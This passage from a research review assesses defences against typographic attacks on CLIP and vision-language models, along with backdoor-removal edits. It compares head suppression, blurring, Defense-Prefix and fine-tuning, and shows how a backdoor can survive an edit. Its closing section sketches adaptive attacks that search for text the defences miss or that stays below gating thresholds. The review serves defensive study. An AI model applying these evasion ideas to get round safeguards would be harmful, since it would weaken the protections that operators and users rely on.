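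$$K\ge\frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

With $p=1\%$, 459 directions give a 99% chance of success, and the method uses 1,024 for a ViT-B head. But it averages the scores of all the directions instead of taking the best one, so a few good matches would hardly affect the result.

A simpler explanation is that the average doesn't depend on finding a text feature. For directions drawn from the normal distribution that Liu and colleagues used, the average positive gradient for token $t$ is

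$$\frac{a_t\,\|v_t-o\|}{\sqrt{2\pi d}},$$

where $o=\sum_t a_t v_t$ is the head's output and $d$ is its number of dimensions. A head therefore gets a high score when it attends to the text patches and what it takes from them differs strongly from its average output. This takes more into account than attention alone, but it doesn't show that the head passes on the words. A head that passed on the unusual colour of a sign could also score high. With a dictionary, a researcher can at least look at the images that activate a feature and see whether they have text in common.

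Liu and colleagues also varied the threshold in the July paper. In ViT-H, a strict threshold selected four heads and raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%. The default selected 15 heads and reached 76.3%, so the first four accounted for more than half of the improvement. A looser threshold selected 24 heads and did no better, at 75.9%.

Both papers select heads only from the last fifth of the layers, which may leave out some text-reading heads. The July paper scored the second half of ViT-H and found few high-scoring heads in layers 22 to 26. The search covers roughly the layers after these, so it would miss any text-reading heads before layer 22.

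### Models that answer questions about images

Both papers also tested vision-language models that answer questions about images. Because these models usually take in all the patch tokens, Liu and colleagues set the output of the selected heads to zero for every token. They trained new dictionaries on the image encoders of Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and tested the models on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images with and without misleading text.

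Suppressing the heads improved accuracy only slightly. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, accuracy on attacks of medium difficulty rose from 71.3% to 73.5%. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, accuracy on the easy attacks rose from 49.9% to 52.3%. The same Gemma model scored 94.6% on images without misleading text, so suppressing the heads recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. Accuracy barely changed for the InternVL models. The random directions from the July paper gave similar results, with average gains of 1.0 to 1.7 points for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 and at most 0.2 for InternVL3.5.

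Gating helped Gemma slightly more than permanent suppression did. Out of 3,166 questions with easy attacks, Gemma answered 1,605 correctly without a defence, 1,636 with the heads always suppressed and 1,653 with gating. For Qwen3-VL, permanent suppression worked slightly better, with 2,416 correct answers compared with 2,406 with gating. One possible reason for the small gains in all these models is that the patch tokens covering the word may contain it even if no attention head moves it elsewhere.

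## Whether the located components are the responsible ones

Suppressing the heads that Liu and colleagues selected makes CLIP much less likely to follow misleading text, and ablating the filters chosen using COAR-Edit largely stopped a backdoor. These results do not establish that the attacks' mechanisms reside in those components. An attack's mechanism consists of the components that detect the trigger or the word and those that turn it into the attacker's answer. Ablation can directly test whether a component's score predicts the effect of removing it and whether removing it weakens the attack, but both can be true of a component that has no part in the mechanism.

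### A component the trigger never touches

Suppose a trigger adds 3 points to a network's raw score for "airplane". A separate filter adds 1.5 points to that score on every image, with or without the trigger. The table shows invented scores for a picture of a frog.

| | Clean | With trigger | Clean, filter removed | With trigger, filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
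| Cat | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Airplane | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Correct-class margin | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Removing the filter restores the network's "frog" output, but the trigger still adds 3 points to the "airplane" score, so the backdoor is intact. A trigger that added 4 points would succeed.

Comparing attacked and clean images doesn't expose the mistake. Removing the filter raises the margin by 1.5 on the attacked image and leaves it unchanged on the clean one, where the closest wrong answer is "cat". COAR-Edit would therefore treat the filter as a strong candidate for removal. A defender could catch the mistake by measuring how much the trigger changes the "airplane" score before and after the edit, instead of measuring only the margin or accuracy.

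A component can take part in the attack and also do other work. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in CLIP that could be suppressed to improve its matching of captions to images. They used 1,000 captioned photographs to choose which heads to suppress, about 31% of them in ViT-B. Suppressing these heads raised the share of captions for which the right image ranked first from 74.8% to 77.4% on photographs and other natural images, but lowered it from 27.7% to 20.3% on pictures of computer code. Heads that seemed harmful on one kind of image were apparently useful on another, so a label such as "text-reading head" may describe only part of what a head does.

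### Disturbance and compensation

An ablation can also weaken an attack just by disturbing the later layers, as Shah and colleagues warned. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes this disturbance as a dose. Setting a value to zero generally disturbs a network by a different amount than setting it to its average over a dataset, so two analysts can measure different effects for the same component.

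The rest of the network can also make up for what is missing. In a language model, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for individual heads in the later layers of several models, although it was incomplete and noisy. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses their approximate formula for the change in the output when an analyst ablates a head:

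$$\Delta \approx -D + R .$$

Here $D$ is what the head adds directly to the output, and $R$ is how much other components restore when the head is removed (self-repair). If a head adds 2.5 to the score of the attacker's answer and other components restore 1.5, direct decomposition gives the head a contribution of 2.5, but ablation lowers the score by only 1.0.

These numbers measure different things, and McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the component that has the effect in the intact network or with those that compensate after the ablation. A defender needs to know about both, because ranking components by ablation effect may miss the head that an attack normally uses, and ranking them by direct contribution may miss the components that keep the attack going once that head is removed.

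The cause of the compensation is disputed. Rushing and Nanda trace part of it to a few MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components write. When an earlier component is removed, these neurons have less to erase, which looks like repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* finds that this opposition is already present in the intact model. In a task where a language model chooses between two names, all seven heads that followed the paper's dose rule showed this opposition. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't prove that the network contains a spare copy of the mechanism.

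Training may change how much a network compensates. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* gives preliminary evidence from one head, tracked while a model was fine-tuned on the name task. The head's self-repair grew roughly in line with training time until the pattern changed abruptly.

This work on compensation concerns language models, and CLIP may behave differently. But Liu and colleagues found that CLIP's text-reading heads share the task. In ViT-B, one head in layer 10 responded to the word "cauliflower" on a neon sign but not to the word "pot" on a sticky note. A head in layer 11 responded clearly to "pot" but only to part of "cauliflower". Scoring heads on one style of writing could therefore miss heads that matter for another.

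Measuring the remaining components again after an ablation can reveal backup components, whose effects should have grown. This would show the defender what else the attack could use, though it wouldn't establish where the mechanism normally resides.

### Locating a behaviour and editing it

Researchers often check a localisation by editing the component it identifies. If the behaviour changes as intended, they take this as evidence that the location is correct. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on facts stored in language models.

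They located facts with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally, then again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle", which makes it lose the answer. The researchers then repeat the noisy run with some internal values restored from the normal one. With $p$ for the probability of the correct answer in each run, the tracing effect is

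$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}}-p_{\text{noisy}}} .$$

In this example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring the values around one layer raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues rewrote 652 facts in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. If tracing showed where to edit, rewriting a fact should work better in layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

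Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. The average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit. Across all conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was also of almost no use for erasing a fact, the edit closest to removing an attack.

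Hase and colleagues attribute this to information building up over many layers, so that an edit in one layer can override what another has stored. A successful edit therefore shows that editing a place is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the place is necessary, that it is the best one to edit, or that it held the behaviour before the edit. They add that causal tracing may still correctly show where the model carries a fact without showing where to change it.

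Shah and colleagues present this as one side of an open dispute. As evidence for the other side, they cite their own edits and work in which some localisation methods recovered a known location in controlled settings.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Causal tracing restores information, while ROME rewrites weights, so a high tracing score need not predict a successful edit. COAR's scores estimate the effect of ablating components, and COAR-Edit then ablates them. Because these are nearly the same intervention, it isn't surprising that the scores are a good guide to the edit. For the same reason, the edit's success confirms the prediction but adds little independent evidence about location.

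For a defender who only wants to ablate components, the results of Shah and colleagues are more relevant, because they measured the effects of ablation on real attacks. The warning from Hase and colleagues becomes more important if the defender uses the scores to choose which weights to retrain, as Shah and colleagues suggest for future work, because the scores measure the effects of ablation rather than retraining.

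Later work suggests that the answer depends on the behaviour and on what counts as success, but it doesn't settle the dispute. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that editing methods based on causal tracing often disturbed similar but unrelated facts, and its method selects individual neurons instead. Precise localisation may therefore help limit side effects even when an edit would succeed without it. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) reports that a language model's recall of facts was localised, while its reasoning by association involved representations spread through the network.

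*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research uses facts because they have a clear target and established measures of success, so it is unclear whether the same patterns hold beyond facts. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and one target answer somewhat resembles a single fact. Typographic attacks depend on the broader ability to read text, so results about facts may transfer less well to them.

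### How well the head scores hold up

Liu and colleagues tested their head scores more thoroughly than most work on either attack. Besides the rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.71 between their scores and the measured effects of single heads, they report how many of the important heads a defender would find. In ViT-B, the top quarter of heads by Clarity Score contained 83% of the quarter with the largest measured effects. In the larger ViT-H, it contained only 46%, which is still better than the 25% expected from a random ranking.

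A score that ranks single heads more accurately also doesn't necessarily select a better group of heads to suppress. In ViT-H, the Text Attribution Score computed from a single shared encoder ranked single heads less accurately than the Clarity Score. Yet suppressing the heads selected with it raised accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 14.9 for those selected with the Clarity Score. This could happen if some heads do the same job or compensate for each other.

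#### Real words and scrambled letters

Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes to find out what the Text Attribution Score responds to. The new ranking of heads correlated with the original at 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H, and it predicted the effects of suppression slightly better. They conclude that the heads detect the form of writing rather than its legibility.

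The evidence is stronger for the score than for the heads. The score finds heads that respond to script, but some of their features also distinguish one word from another. A head that passes on the identity of a word must also respond to letter shapes, so it could score high in both tests. In a separate test with 100 different words, many text features responded selectively to particular words. For 69% of the text features in ViT-B's last layer, one word appeared on at least half of the ten images that activated the feature most.

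The two models differed on other replacements. In ViT-H, rankings obtained with a texture, a solid rectangle or a blank border hardly predicted the effects of suppression, with correlations of at most 0.175. In ViT-B, a solid or blank border still gave a correlation of about 0.55, almost as high as the 0.57 for real words. Some of the heads selected in ViT-B may therefore respond to borders in general, so calling them simply text-reading heads would be misleading, even though suppressing them does help against written text.

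#### When the scoring images share words

The Clarity Score assumes that images that activate a text feature have little else in common. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding different kinds of text to 2,500 images before scoring the heads. They also recalculated the score using DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, to compare the same top images. The table shows how each ranking correlates with the measured effects of suppression.

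| Added to the images | ViT-B, compared by CLIP | ViT-B, compared by DINOv2 | ViT-H, compared by CLIP | ViT-H, compared by DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| One repeated word | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Words from a set of 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Words from a set of 100 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

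In ViT-H, the score became useless with five words. CLIP rates unrelated pictures as similar if they carry the same word, so features for that word look as clear as features for an object. One repeated word did less harm, probably because it made all the images more alike and left more of the ranking intact.

DINOv2 largely avoids the problem, which suggests that the features still separated text from objects and that CLIP was the wrong tool for comparing the images. An attacker wouldn't normally control the scoring images, since the model's owner chooses them. But the owner could accidentally create the problem by using a collection that repeats a few labels, such as product photographs or medical scans.

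#### Suppressing random heads

A more direct control is to suppress the same number of heads chosen at random. For each CLIP model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers and suppressed them in the same way as the heads chosen by the Clarity Score. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Attacked images: random average | Attacked images: best random set | Attacked images: selected heads | Clean images: random average | Clean images: selected heads |
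|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | −5.1 | +11.8 | +18.6 | −11.6 | −0.4 |
| ViT-L | −0.8 | +11.7 | +14.6 | −8.2 | −0.3 |
| ViT-H | +7.9 | +16.5 | +23.3 | −4.3 | −0.5 |
| ViT-g | +4.8 | +16.4 | +18.5 | −3.9 | −0.8 |
| ViT-bigG | −3.7 | +12.6 | +12.8 | −8.9 | −3.3 |

The selected heads beat all 20 random sets in every model. If the selection were no better than another random draw, this would happen about 5% of the time in any one model and far less often in all five. The control is good evidence that the choice of heads matters.

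It also shows why an improvement in attacked accuracy is, by itself, weak evidence that the suppressed heads are the responsible ones. Suppressing random heads raised attacked accuracy on average in two of the models, and the best random set in ViT-bigG came within 0.2 points of the selected heads. Some random sets probably included text-reading heads by chance. The paper gives slightly different names for the attacked images in the random and selected tests, so the 0.2-point difference shouldn't count for much.

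The evidence is much weaker for models that answer questions about images. In Gemma 3 12B, Liu and colleagues compared the selected heads with one random set of the same size. On the easy attacks, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 51.7% with the selected heads and to 51.8% with the random ones. On the medium attacks, both raised it from 48.6% to about 49.6%. The selected heads did better only on the hard attacks, by 28 questions out of 3,166. The choice of heads therefore can't explain most of the small improvement on easy and medium attacks.

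InternVL3.5 has the clearest example of a component that encodes text but is not responsible for the errors. One feature in a selected head responded to typewriter keys, lettering on bottles and stamped metal, so it detects text well. But suppressing the selected heads changed the number of correct answers by at most three on any question set. Retraining the dictionaries also changed much of the selection in the deepest layer. The model may process misleading text through other components.

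#### Improvements without an attack

Suppressing heads can improve CLIP's accuracy even on unattacked images. Lin and colleagues weren't looking for text-reading heads, but after adding some ImageNet examples to the data used to choose which heads to suppress, they raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 68.1% to 69.2% in ViT-B, from 72.6% to 74.1% in ViT-L and from 76.2% to 77.3% in ViT-H. An increase of a point or two on attacked images could therefore be a general improvement unrelated to the attack.

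This is unlikely to explain most of the results for typographic attacks on CLIP. The heads selected by the Clarity Score raised attacked accuracy by far more than that, while clean accuracy fell slightly in every model. But it could explain Dyslexify's result on the skin-lesion images of HAM10k, where clean and attacked accuracy rose by almost the same amount.

The random sets don't rule out this explanation, because most of them made the models worse on clean images. A stricter control would suppress the same number of late-layer heads, chosen solely to improve clean accuracy, and then test the model on attacked images. If this protected CLIP as well as suppressing the supposed text-reading heads did, the improvement wouldn't be evidence that the attack works through the text-reading heads.

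## What removal costs and how it compares with other defences

Suppressing text-reading heads protects CLIP from misleading words by making it worse at reading. Clean accuracy on photographs of objects doesn't measure this loss, so a defender has to test reading separately and then check whether another defence would give the same protection with less damage to the model's abilities.

### The loss of reading

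Hufe and colleagues measured the loss on IIIT5K, a benchmark of pictures that each show a single word. CLIP picks the word from a list, just as it picks an object's name from a set of captions. Each picture has a small list of 50 words, where guessing would be right 2% of the time, and a medium list of 1,000. The table shows accuracy before and after Dyslexify removed its selected heads.

| Model | Heads removed | Small list before | After | Medium list before | After |
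|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 55.5% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 65.8% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 15.3% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 63.5% | 51.3% | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| ViT-g | 29 | 65.1% | 51.4% | 37.3% | 27.3% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 74.8% | 54.5% | 45.1% | 29.4% |

On the small list, Dyslexify lowered ViT-B's reading accuracy by 30.5 points, more than half of its original level. ViT-H lost 12.2 points and ViT-bigG lost 20.4. None of the models lost the ability to read entirely, and the edited ViT-bigG still reads about as well as the original ViT-B.

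Losing more reading ability didn't bring more protection. On ImageNet-100 images with added words, ViT-H gained slightly more than ViT-B (21.3 points compared with 19.9) and lost less than half as much reading ability. ViT-H may have other heads that carry words more weakly. In IIIT5K the word is the only thing in the picture, so a weak signal could be enough to identify it but too weak to outweigh an object in an ordinary photograph.

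Object benchmarks miss this loss because naming the object rarely requires reading. Some ImageNet-100 photographs do contain text, but when Hufe and colleagues looked at the images that drew the most attention from one text-reading head in ViT-B, they found watermarks and copyright tags. These have nothing to do with the object, so a model can still name the object without reading them. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points in any of the five models.

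Hufe and colleagues recommend the edited models for safety-critical uses where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading, and advise against them where reading helps. The models are probably suitable for classifying skin lesions, because the diagnosis depends on how the lesion looks. They are unsuitable for searching product photographs or filtering hateful memes, since much of the relevant information is in the words.

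Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that suppressing text-reading heads impairs some legitimate reading, but they leave measuring the loss to future work. Their methods protect most CLIP models better than Dyslexify does, but it is unclear whether they also impair reading more.

### Blurring the text

A defender can also remove the text from the image instead of changing the model. Hufe and colleagues tested this by using PaddleOCR, a program that finds text in images, then blurring every region it marked and giving the blurred images to CLIP. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with added words.

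| Model | No defence | Dyslexify | Blurring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| ViT-g | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 80.5% |

Blurring beat Dyslexify on all five models, by 1.7 points on ViT-B and 10.8 on ViT-g. Blurring changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points in either direction. Adding Dyslexify to blurring brought no real benefit and slightly lowered accuracy on four models.

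A blurred word still hides the part of the object behind it. ViT-g scored 83.2% on clean images and 79.6% on blurred ones, so hidden parts of the object can explain at most about 4 points of the accuracy lost under attack. With Dyslexify, ViT-g scored 68.8% under attack, about 14 points below its clean score, so most of that gap must come from the words themselves.

Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring adds computation for every image, whereas Dyslexify runs once per model and adds none afterwards. They also argue that blurring doesn't show how the attack works inside the network.

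The first reply is correct, but the text detector's running time isn't reported. If it took 20 milliseconds per image, blurring about 190,000 images would take as long as Dyslexify's search for ViT-B, roughly an hour. That could matter for a company that processes billions of images or on a device with little computing power, but hardly for a clinic that checks a few hundred skin lesions a day and wants the most accurate result. The second reply is a good reason to study text-reading heads, but it gives a defender no reason to prefer removing them.

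A better argument for Dyslexify is that blurring works only if the detector finds the text. The test used words in three ordinary computer fonts, which are very easy to detect. Hufe and colleagues report no results for blurring on the handwritten collections, where a detector might miss more text. On this evidence, blurring is the better defence against printed words, but it might not be better against handwriting.

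### Changing the captions

CLIP compares an image with captions, so a defender can also change the captions. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, left both encoders unchanged and learned a single vector, [DP], that acts as a new word before each class name. The caption "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a dog wearing a tag that reads "mouse" has a similarity of 0.28 to the mouse caption and 0.25 to the dog caption, so CLIP answers "mouse". If the prefix lowers the mouse similarity to 0.22 and leaves the dog similarity at 0.25, CLIP answers "dog". The prefix is trained to produce this kind of change.

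Training uses pairs of images, a photograph $x$ and the same photograph $\bar{x}$ with a wrong class name written on it. It adjusts the prefix to minimise

$$L=-\log p_{\mathrm{DP}}(y\mid\bar{x})+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{DP}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the true class, and $p$ and $p_{\mathrm{DP}}$ are CLIP's probabilities with plain and prefixed captions, respectively. The first term rewards the right answer on the attacked image. The second penalises changes that the prefix makes to the probabilities on the clean image, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, to keep the class names close to their normal meaning. Azuma and Matsui set $\lambda$ to 3.

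They compared the prefix with two earlier defences that change the model. One is a *learned projection* from Materzyńska and colleagues, an extra linear layer on CLIP's outputs meant to separate what an image shows from what is written in it. The other is *weight interpolation*, which comes from the same work as the PAINT photographs. It fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images, then moves the original weights part of the way (35% in this test) towards the fine-tuned ones. The table gives average accuracy for a ViT-B/32 model.

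| Defence | Clean images | Synthetic attacks | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| Weight interpolation | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The projection worked nearly as well as Defense-Prefix on real attacks but lowered accuracy on clean images by 12 points. Interpolation did best on synthetic attacks, which resemble the images used for fine-tuning, and worst on real ones.

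Unlike all the defences that change the image encoder, Defense-Prefix preserves the model's full ability to read, because the owner can use the prefix to ask about objects and leave it out to ask about words. Stored image vectors also remain valid. Azuma and Matsui also learned a prefix for a different CLIP model and used it in an object detector built on CLIP. It made the detector more robust to added text without further training of the detector. But the prefix can't protect a system that uses only the image encoder, because there is no caption to change.

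### How the ranking depends on the photographs

Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify with Defense-Prefix on ViT-L and found that the better defence depended on the image collection. Defense-Prefix led by 82.8% to 60.6% on the 180 photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues. Dyslexify led by 71.0% to 62.2% on the 1,000 images of RTA-100 and by 76.4% to 71.8% on PAINT.

Liu and colleagues reran both defences and found the same reversal. The table shows their ViT-L results for these defences and for their own two ways of choosing heads, the Clarity Score and the normalised Text Attribution Score (nTAS).

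| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 54.6% | 46.2% | 60.9% | 58.2% |
| Defense-Prefix | 79.8% | 62.9% | 77.2% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Dyslexify | 79.5% | 69.3% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 79.6% | 66.2% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 72.8% |
| Heads chosen by nTAS | 79.9% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 74.2% |

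On this model, Defense-Prefix did best on one collection and Dyslexify on the other three. The photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues contain only eight misleading words, so a defence that happens to handle two or three of them well scores much higher there. RTA-100 covers 100 categories, so it is probably a better guide to how well a defence handles words the defender didn't anticipate.

The methods of Liu and colleagues have a clearer lead in the larger models. Averaged over all five models, accuracy on RTA-100 was 63.6% with Defense-Prefix, 66.1% with Dyslexify and 70.8% with nTAS. On the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, Defense-Prefix did almost as well as the Clarity Score in ViT-B (84.4% compared with 86.2%) but far worse in ViT-bigG (50.0% compared with 83.1%). But the Clarity Score lowered ViT-bigG's accuracy on clean images by 3.3 points, while Defense-Prefix did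 not lower it.

These comparisons are not exact, because the methods seem to have been tested on different numbers of photographs. The percentages for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify are consistent with 180 photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues and 103 from PAINT, while those for the two head scores are consistent with 160 and 110. If the 160 are among the 180, the 20 missing photographs can't explain the main differences on that dataset. In ViT-L, the Clarity Score version would reach 73.3% if it got all 20 right, which is still below Defense-Prefix. Averaged over the five models, it would score about 73% even if it got all 20 wrong, compared with 67.8% for Defense-Prefix.

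Dyslexify needs fewer computing resources than training the prefix on some models. For ViT-B, Hufe and colleagues needed about four hours to train the prefix and one hour to run Dyslexify on the same GPU. For ViT-L, both took about six and a half hours. On a smaller GPU with 24 GB of memory, they could run Dyslexify on every model but couldn't train the prefix for anything larger than ViT-L.

### Models that generate text

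Dyslexify would probably do little to protect a model such as LLaVA, because it defends only the class token, and LLaVA's language model receives the patch tokens directly.

When Liu and colleagues suppressed the selected heads for every token instead, the gains were small at every model size. On the hardest attacks, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 63.1% in the largest Qwen3-VL model and from 38.6% to 40.7% in the smaller Gemma 3 model. In the three InternVL3.5 models, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points on any set of questions.

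These tests used only the benchmark's questions about objects, not its questions about text, so they can't measure how much reading ability the models lost. That loss matters more for a chatbot than for most classifiers.

*Read or Ignore* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, RIO-Bench. Each of its 3,166 test scenes has one question about an object and one about text that was already in the photograph. Both questions are asked with and without a misleading word added to the photograph. A model that ignores all text does well on the object questions but badly on the text questions, so it can't get a high overall score.

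Waseda and colleagues fine-tuned six models in two ways, using 16,000 examples each time. The first used only attacked object questions, which teaches a model to ignore text. The second used equal numbers of attacked object questions and attacked text questions. The table gives accuracy on attacked multiple-choice object questions and on text questions without an attack.

| Model | Object, attacked: before | Ignore-text training | Mixed training | Text, clean: before | Ignore-text training | Mixed training |
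|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 49.5% | 30.3% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.3% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 54.5% | 15.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.9% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 84.6% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 59.2% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 65.5% | 58.5% | 81.3% |
| SmolVLM 2B | 51.3% | 94.9% | 93.3% | 72.3% | 35.4% | 68.9% |

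Both kinds of training nearly eliminated the errors on attacked object questions, but ignore-text training lowered reading scores in every model. LLaVA-1.5 13B's reading score fell by 39 points from 54.5. Mixed training kept reading scores within 4 points of the original or improved them.

The multiple-choice results for attacked objects probably overstate the protection. The added word is always one of the three wrong options, so a model can learn to rule out whichever option is written in the picture. This would explain why Qwen3-VL, after mixed training, scored 99.4% on the hardest attacks and only 98.1% without an attack. On open-ended questions, which have no options to rule out, mixed training raised the same model's score under attack from 29.4 to 52.8, compared with 60.0 without an attack. This score rises when the model names the object and falls when it names the written word.

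A simpler defence changes only the model's instructions. It goes back to *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), which tested LLaVA and similar models on images with added text. The model first describes the picture while ignoring any writing, then answers the question using its description. When Waseda and colleagues tried this on six models, accuracy on attacked multiple-choice object questions rose in four and fell in two. Accuracy at reading text in unattacked images fell in five of the six, and answers took about twice as long.

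The image encoder may also be the wrong place for a defence in these models. In LLaVA, the encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so any permanent edit to it changes the encoding in the same way whether or not the user wants the text read.

Waseda and colleagues tested this by applying mixed training to one part of the model at a time. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, training the language model alone gave 97.8% on attacked objects and 50.5% on clean text, nearly as good as training both parts. Training the image encoder alone gave 83.8% and 41.7%. They found a similar contrast in Qwen2.5-VL, but that result is weaker evidence because the training may have barely changed the encoder. After encoder-only training, the model's scores on clean objects and on both kinds of text question were identical to the original ones.

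Giving the encoder the instruction as well would avoid this limit. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a written instruction and can represent either the object or the text. Instructing it to ignore text made it more robust to typographic attacks. Such an encoder requires new training, whereas Dyslexify works on existing models.

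### Attacks designed to get around the defence

All these results come from tests against attackers who know nothing about the defence. Researchers normally also test a defence against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed to get around it. Hufe and colleagues write that such a test isn't feasible for Dyslexify, because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise a written word.

But an attacker can work without gradients by trying many versions of the text and keeping the one that works best. Dyslexify finds heads in much the same way, by trying candidates and measuring accuracy.

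Even a crude search can be much more effective than a single attempt. If each version of an image had a 10% chance of fooling the edited model, independently of the others, 20 versions would give the attacker an 88% chance of finding one that works:

$$1-(1-0.1)^{20}\approx 0.88 .$$

Attempts on the same photograph are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. But the calculation shows why attacked accuracy with one random word per image is a poor guide to how a model would fare against an attacker who can keep trying. The attacker could also use gradients to adjust the text's position, size, colour and tilt, which can change gradually, unlike the word itself.

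Liu and colleagues are more open about this gap. They expect a change of wording or font to make little difference, because their scores rank heads similarly for real words and scrambled letters. They say extreme warping, very low contrast, or text that works through heads they didn't select might get around the defence. They tested none of these. An attacker could also target their gated version with text that changes the answer while keeping each selected head's output below its threshold.

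Blurring and Defense-Prefix need the same kind of test. The attacker would look for lettering that CLIP can read but the text detector misses when attacking blurring, and for words whose captions still match the image after the prefix is added when attacking Defense-Prefix. A fair comparison would allow the same number of attempts per photograph against each defence and count a photograph as safe only if every attempt fails. Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues reports such a test, so the rankings above may not hold against an attacker who adapts.
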